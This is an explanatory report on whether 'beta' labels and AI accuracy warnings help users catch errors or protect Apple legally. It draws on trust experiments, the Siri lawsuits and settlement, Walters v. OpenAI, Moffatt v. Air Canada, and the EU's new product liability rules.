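Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, studied disclaimers attached to single answers. They showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, seven of which had a disclaimer, such as a line saying the advice was no substitute for a professional opinion. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would get a second opinion. The exchanges also differed in other ways and came in a fixed order, so the survey can't isolate the disclaimers' effect.

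The same survey suggests why people need help. They trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale. But 36 percent still thought one piece of inaccurate advice, about a headache with disturbed vision, was accurate.

### Less trust or better judgement?

A warning can lower people's trust in every answer without helping them pick out the wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and a user accepts 90% of each group, which is 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. If a warning lowers the acceptance rate to 80% for both groups, the user accepts 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The user therefore avoids one mistake but also rejects nine more right answers.

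Users who check the answers they doubt do better than those who reject them, though checking takes some time. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) therefore distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it, and acting on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. A person can suspect that an answer is wrong and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people acted on an answer, and few measured doubt or checking directly.

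Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, "source-focused interventions" made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of the false claims they read. More specific help seemed to work better. In another experiment, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail got better at catching its errors on three kinds of task.

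Links to sources can also help people judge which answers to rely on. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI assistant. The researchers had prepared the assistant's answers, some right and some wrong, using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. They varied whether the answers included explanations or sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

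This makes the source links that iDrop News noticed in Siri AI more promising than the label. A link belongs to a particular answer, so it can help someone tell a good answer, such as a correct eclipse date, from a bad one, such as an outdated subway fare. The label can't do this because it is the same for every answer.

Links help only people who follow them, though, and the linked source can be out of date. Fluent explanations are a bigger concern. Apple promotes Siri AI's detailed, engaging responses, and if people react to the assistant as they did to Theta, some of that detail will make wrong answers more convincing.

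### What about the word "beta"?

None of these experiments or the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table tested the word "beta". Another study may have, but the main evidence on warnings comes from notices that explicitly mention mistakes.

"Beta" is vaguer than those notices. Even technology journalists have read it in different ways. In May 2026, MacRumors took the label to mean that the new Siri was "essentially unfinished". In December 2024, Cult of Mac wrote that Apple Intelligence was still in beta, "and that means mistakes can happen". Someone who reads it the first way may expect missing languages or a crash. Only the second reading gives people a reason to doubt a fluent answer, and they still have to work out that they should check it.

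If "AI can make mistakes" has little effect, "beta" probably has even less, because it is vaguer and most people see it once in Settings. But it is uncertain whether the accuracy warning has little effect, because the medical students had little room to become more cautious. "Beta" might also work differently from an accuracy warning. It could discourage cautious people from turning on Siri AI, which would protect them without leading anyone to check an answer. It could also reassure people, who might assume that Apple is finding and fixing the mistakes.

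Repeating a warning isn't an easy remedy. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes two ways disclaimers can backfire. People who keep seeing the same disclaimer may stop noticing it, and others may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. The first risk is lower for the beta label, but only because people see it so rarely.

### When Siri reads the answer aloud

The experiments used written answers, but people often hear Siri's answers. In its June announcement, Apple promoted Siri AI for people on the go with an Apple Watch, AirPods or CarPlay, which shows iPhone apps on a car's screen. Someone who isn't looking at a screen won't see a notice at the bottom of a chat window, and a driver can't safely follow a link.

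Listening also makes it harder to examine the answer itself. A listener who notices an odd number can't look at it again, as a reader could, and has to remember it or ask Siri to repeat it. Asking again may not help, as the Reddit user whose shopping list was missing items got the same incomplete list the second time.

The studies of written warnings probably overstate how much a similar warning would help someone listening to Siri AI, because participants could see the warning while they read the answer. The findings about sources apply better to questions people ask at home with the phone in their hand. Siri AI keeps past conversations in its app, so someone who heard an answer in the car can look it up later if they have a reason to.

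Apple could have Siri say after every answer that it might be wrong, but that would soon become tiresome, especially for people setting a timer. It would be more useful if Siri briefly said where an answer came from when the details matter. Someone who hears that a check-in time comes from last year's booking email can spot the problem without looking at a screen. The experiments above didn't test this, but it is closer than a beta label to the sources that helped people judge Theta's answers.

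## Does the label protect Apple in law when Siri is wrong?

The beta label would probably give Apple only limited protection. In the lawsuit over the first Siri, Apple argued that the case should be dismissed because of its beta notices. The judge disagreed, though Apple won for other reasons. No court seems to have decided whether the word "beta" excuses a false answer from an AI assistant. In the European Union, companies can't use a label or a contract to escape the new product liability rules, but those rules cover only some kinds of harm.

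How much the label protects Apple depends largely on the customer's complaint. Someone who bought an iPhone for features that didn't work as advertised has a complaint about advertising even if Siri never told them anything false, and it matters whether they saw the label before paying. If someone misses a flight because Siri AI gave the wrong time, the complaint is about a false answer, whether or not they saw an ad. The label then helps Apple only if it gave them a reason to doubt what Siri said.

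### The lawsuit over the first Siri

Frank Fazio, an iPhone 4S owner from New York, sued Apple on 6 March 2012, about five months after the first Siri came out as a beta. Three other buyers joined the case, and they sought a class action for everyone in the United States who had bought the phone. They claimed that they had paid extra because of Siri, and that it often couldn't do what Apple's ads showed. One of them, Daniel Balassone, tried requests like those in an ad about a guitarist. When he asked how to play an A chord, Siri offered to search the web for "how do you plan a quart?"

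Apple (2012) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the buyers had ignored its disclosures. It had called Siri a beta at the launch event, in the press release and on its website, and a presenter at the event had told the audience that Siri was "not perfect". Apple relied on *Freeman v. Time*, a 1995 case about a sweepstakes mailing. The appeals court ruled that no reasonable reader could have missed the conditions, because they were printed right next to the promise of a prize.

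Judge Claudia Wilken of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California didn't accept the comparison. In her July 2013 *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, she pointed out that the television ads didn't mention the beta. On Apple's website, the notice was often at the bottom of the page, in much smaller type and well away from the description of Siri. The notices weren't enough to end the case at the start, but Wilken wrote that Apple might still be able to use them "as a defense on the facts", meaning later in the case, once there was evidence to weigh.

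Apple won that ruling anyway, because Wilken found that the buyers hadn't explained exactly what Apple had led them to believe or how Siri fell short of it. She gave them another chance, and they claimed that the ads had made them expect Siri to work "on a consistent basis". Wilken had already asked their lawyers how often Siri would have to succeed, and whether 90 or 50 percent would be enough, but they never gave a figure.

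The judge dismissed the case for good in February 2014 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, 2014). She also ruled that phrases such as "this amazing assistant" were puffery, or praise too vague to support a lawsuit, and that reasonable buyers don't expect ads to show failed attempts. This time she mentioned the word "beta" only in her summary of the facts.

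The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal by two votes to one in *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2016). The majority agreed that the buyers had never defined the consistency they expected. Judge Silverman, dissenting, thought their complaint was simply that Siri didn't do the specific things shown in the ads. He pointed out that refrigerators aren't advertised as keeping food cold "consistently" either, but buyers reasonably expect them to. None of the three judges mentioned the beta label. The decision isn't binding precedent, and the court refused to rehear the case in May 2016, according to Truth in Advertising's *Apple's Siri*.

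Apple therefore won because the complaint was vague, and the beta notices had little to do with it. Someone suing over Siri AI's consistency today would probably face Wilken's question about how often it should succeed, which would be hard to answer while nobody has published a sound error rate. Apple's description of Siri AI as "your most helpful and trusted AI assistant" is probably puffery too. Demonstrations of specific tasks are riskier for Apple, because Wilken accepted in 2013 that they could be the basis of a claim.

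Apple's notices for Siri AI are better placed than the old ones in some respects, but the clearest is still the button in Settings. People see it only after they have bought the phone, which is too late to correct what an ad led them to expect.

### The $250 million settlement

Buyers did much better in *Landsheft v. Apple*, the lawsuit over the Siri features that Apple previewed in 2024. They first sued on 19 March 2025, according to the *Settlement Agreement* (2026), twelve days after Apple postponed the features.

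The buyers accused Apple of advertising Siri features that didn't exist yet, so they didn't need to define how often the features should work. In *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, their lawyers, Clarkson, Hart, Thompson and colleagues (2026), said they hired experts to survey consumers and estimate how much people had overpaid. One of their reasons for settling was that the law is unclear on how to measure the harm when a company advertises AI features.

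Apple agreed to settle in December 2025, and the terms became public in May 2026. Apple admitted no wrongdoing and told 9to5Mac that it had settled to "stay focused on doing what we do best". In *$250 Million Settlement Proposed in Apple AI False Advertising Case*, Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, one of the buyers' law firms, called the deal one of the largest in a false advertising case.

The settlement covers US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. That is about 37 million phones. The standard payment is $25 per phone, but it can fall if many people file claims or rise to as much as $95 if few do.

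Lawyers' fees will take an estimated $70 million of the $250 million settlement, leaving about $180 million before other costs (Mealey's, *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims*, 2026). *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that the buyers' lawyers expected payments of at least $61 per phone unless claims rose sharply. At that rate, $180 million would pay for about 3 million phones, or 8 percent of the 37 million eligible. If the owners of all the eligible phones claimed, they would get about $5 per phone.

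Judge Noël Wise preliminarily approved the settlement on 17 July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Five of the plaintiffs had objected that some buyers' claims were worth much more than others. Wise disagreed, reasoning that the promised Siri features had the same value on every eligible phone. Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to file a claim, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026). Wise's order schedules the final approval hearing for 29 September 2027, though the court can change the date. Nobody will be paid before final approval.

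The beta label doesn't seem to have played any part in the approval. Wise didn't discuss it in her order, and she made no finding on whether Apple had broken the law. Apple could have pointed to the "coming in beta" line on its 2024 marketing page, and the lawyers may have argued about that in private. It would have been a poor defence, because people who read that a feature is coming in beta expect a rough version of it, and these buyers didn't get one.

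Siri AI has been released, so a lawsuit claiming that it works badly would be more like Fazio's than Landsheft's. The label would be more relevant in such a case, but the buyers would also have to show what level of performance Apple had led them to expect.

### Do warnings protect AI companies?

The best-known American ruling on an AI company's warnings is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. The summary wrongly described the lawsuit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost.

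OpenAI's warnings helped its defense in two ways, according to passages of the ruling quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025). Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and knew from experience that it made things up, so the court decided that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the accusation as fact without checking it. The court also counted the warnings among OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors, which made it harder for Walters to show that the company had been reckless about the truth.

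Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes hallucinate. The court rejected this argument because it would make developers liable for every mistake, no matter how careful they were. Apple could use the court's reasoning with or without a beta label.

The case was a weak test of warnings because Walters would have lost even without them. He admitted he had suffered no actual damage, and Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. For this reason, Goldman thought the ruling offered only limited guidance. The warnings also didn't end the case quickly. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court refused without explanation to dismiss it at the start, and OpenAI won only after both sides had gathered evidence.

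A lawsuit by a company with real losses would be a better test. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google over false statements in Google's AI search summaries and says it lost customers because of them. In mid-2025 the two sides were still arguing over whether a state or federal court should hear the case.

The law was still unsettled in July 2026. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, called it an open question whether courts would give warnings less weight as AI became more accurate and more trusted. The more people rely on these systems, the harder it is to argue that a reasonable user wouldn't believe them. Tedone expects harder cases when people act on a false answer or repeat it widely.

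Apple would have a weaker argument than OpenAI had, because Riehl had seen an explicit warning about mistakes many times, and "beta" is vaguer and easier to miss. If Apple also argued that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, it would be relying on common knowledge instead of the label.

*Walters* was also about harm to someone else's reputation. Most people harmed by a false answer from Siri AI will be its own users, who trusted it about a flight or a bill. The closest example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal still awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, because a customer had no reason to think one part of the site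 was less reliable than another.

That decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada was responsible for describing its own fares. Apple would be in a similar position if Siri AI misstated Apple's own returns policy. If Siri AI gave the wrong time for another company's flight, the traveller would first have to persuade a court that Apple had a legal duty to get the time right.

### Apple's terms

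Apple's licence terms probably protect it more than the label does against claims by American users. In the first Siri case, Apple argued that its terms ruled out any implied warranty of merchantability, a legal promise that a product is fit for ordinary use.

Apple's licences for recent versions of iOS provide the software "as is" and don't guarantee that information from its services is accurate. They also limit damages to $250, except where the law requires otherwise for personal injury. The iOS 27 licence probably has similar terms. Clauses like these cover the whole operating system, so calling one feature a beta adds little legal protection.

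Apple's terms protect it less against people who aren't suing as users. If Siri AI falsely told someone that their neighbour had been convicted of fraud, the neighbour might never have agreed to those terms or seen the beta label.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to pay for certain kinds of harm caused by a defective product, even if they weren't careless. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still covers older products.

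Software, including operating systems and AI systems, now clearly counts as a product under the directive. The directive also covers online services that a product needs for one of its functions, and the preamble gives voice assistants that control devices as an example. So Apple probably couldn't avoid liability by showing that a mistake came from its servers and not from the Mac.

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work, and damage to property unless the owner used it only for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, though a customer may be able to recover those under other laws.

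The table applies these rules to some possible Siri AI errors on a Mac, since Siri AI isn't available on iPhones in the EU.

| Siri AI's error | Result | Does this kind of harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the dose in a doctor's email | The user falls ill | Yes |
| Gives the wrong instructions for turning off a water valve | The user's kitchen floods | Yes |
| Deletes family photos while carrying out another request | The user loses personal data | Yes |
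| Deletes a client's files | The user loses work data | No |
| Gives the wrong departure time | The user misses a flight and buys another ticket | No |

Many of the errors people are likely to notice, such as wrong fares, times and booking numbers, cause only financial loss or wasted time. Users could not claim compensation for either under the directive, with or without the beta label.

### An example: the wrong dose

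Suppose a woman in Dublin buys a new Mac in 2027 and turns on Siri AI. Her doctor has emailed her instructions to take 5 mg of a medicine. She asks Siri AI for the dose, it tells her 50 mg, and she takes that much and ends up in hospital.

She would have to prove that Siri AI was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how the company presented it, so Apple could point to the word "beta". But according to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. "Beta" is also a poor warning, because it doesn't identify the danger that Siri AI might misread a number.

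Apple couldn't rely on its licence terms either. The directive doesn't allow a company to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so a $250 limit on damages would have no effect on this claim.

Apple's better argument would be that she should have checked the email. A court can reduce or refuse her compensation if her own fault contributed to the injury. An instruction to check medical information, shown beside the answer, would help Apple much more than a beta label she had seen months earlier.

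She might also have trouble proving what happened. A court can order Apple to hand over relevant evidence it has, but Apple designed its servers not to keep the personal data in a request. The best evidence might be the conversation saved in her own Siri app. If the case is still too technical for her to prove in full, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, as long as she shows this is likely.

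If Apple had supplied her Mac to a shop before the new rules began, the 1985 directive would normally apply, even if she bought it afterwards. But under the new directive, a software update can count as a new product if it substantially changes the original. No court seems to have decided whether adding Siri AI to an older Mac would be a big enough change.

### Is a false answer a defect?

Apple could also argue that the wrong dose was bad information, not a software defect. The preamble to the new directive states that information isn't a product. The EU's highest court reached a similar result under the old rules in 2021, in a case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone. The newspaper had printed a health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic reaction. The court ruled that the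 wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

In May 2025, an American judge made a related distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the chatbot app's design, but not about the ideas or expression in its conversations.

The woman in Dublin could reasonably reply that the doctor's email was correct and Siri AI got the number wrong while doing the job it was built for. That looks more like a fault in the product than the newspaper's bad advice does. Her case would be harder if Siri AI had accurately repeated a wrong dose from a website, because the error would then have been in the source. Many hallucinations fall between these two examples, and no court seems to have decided how the new directive applies to them.
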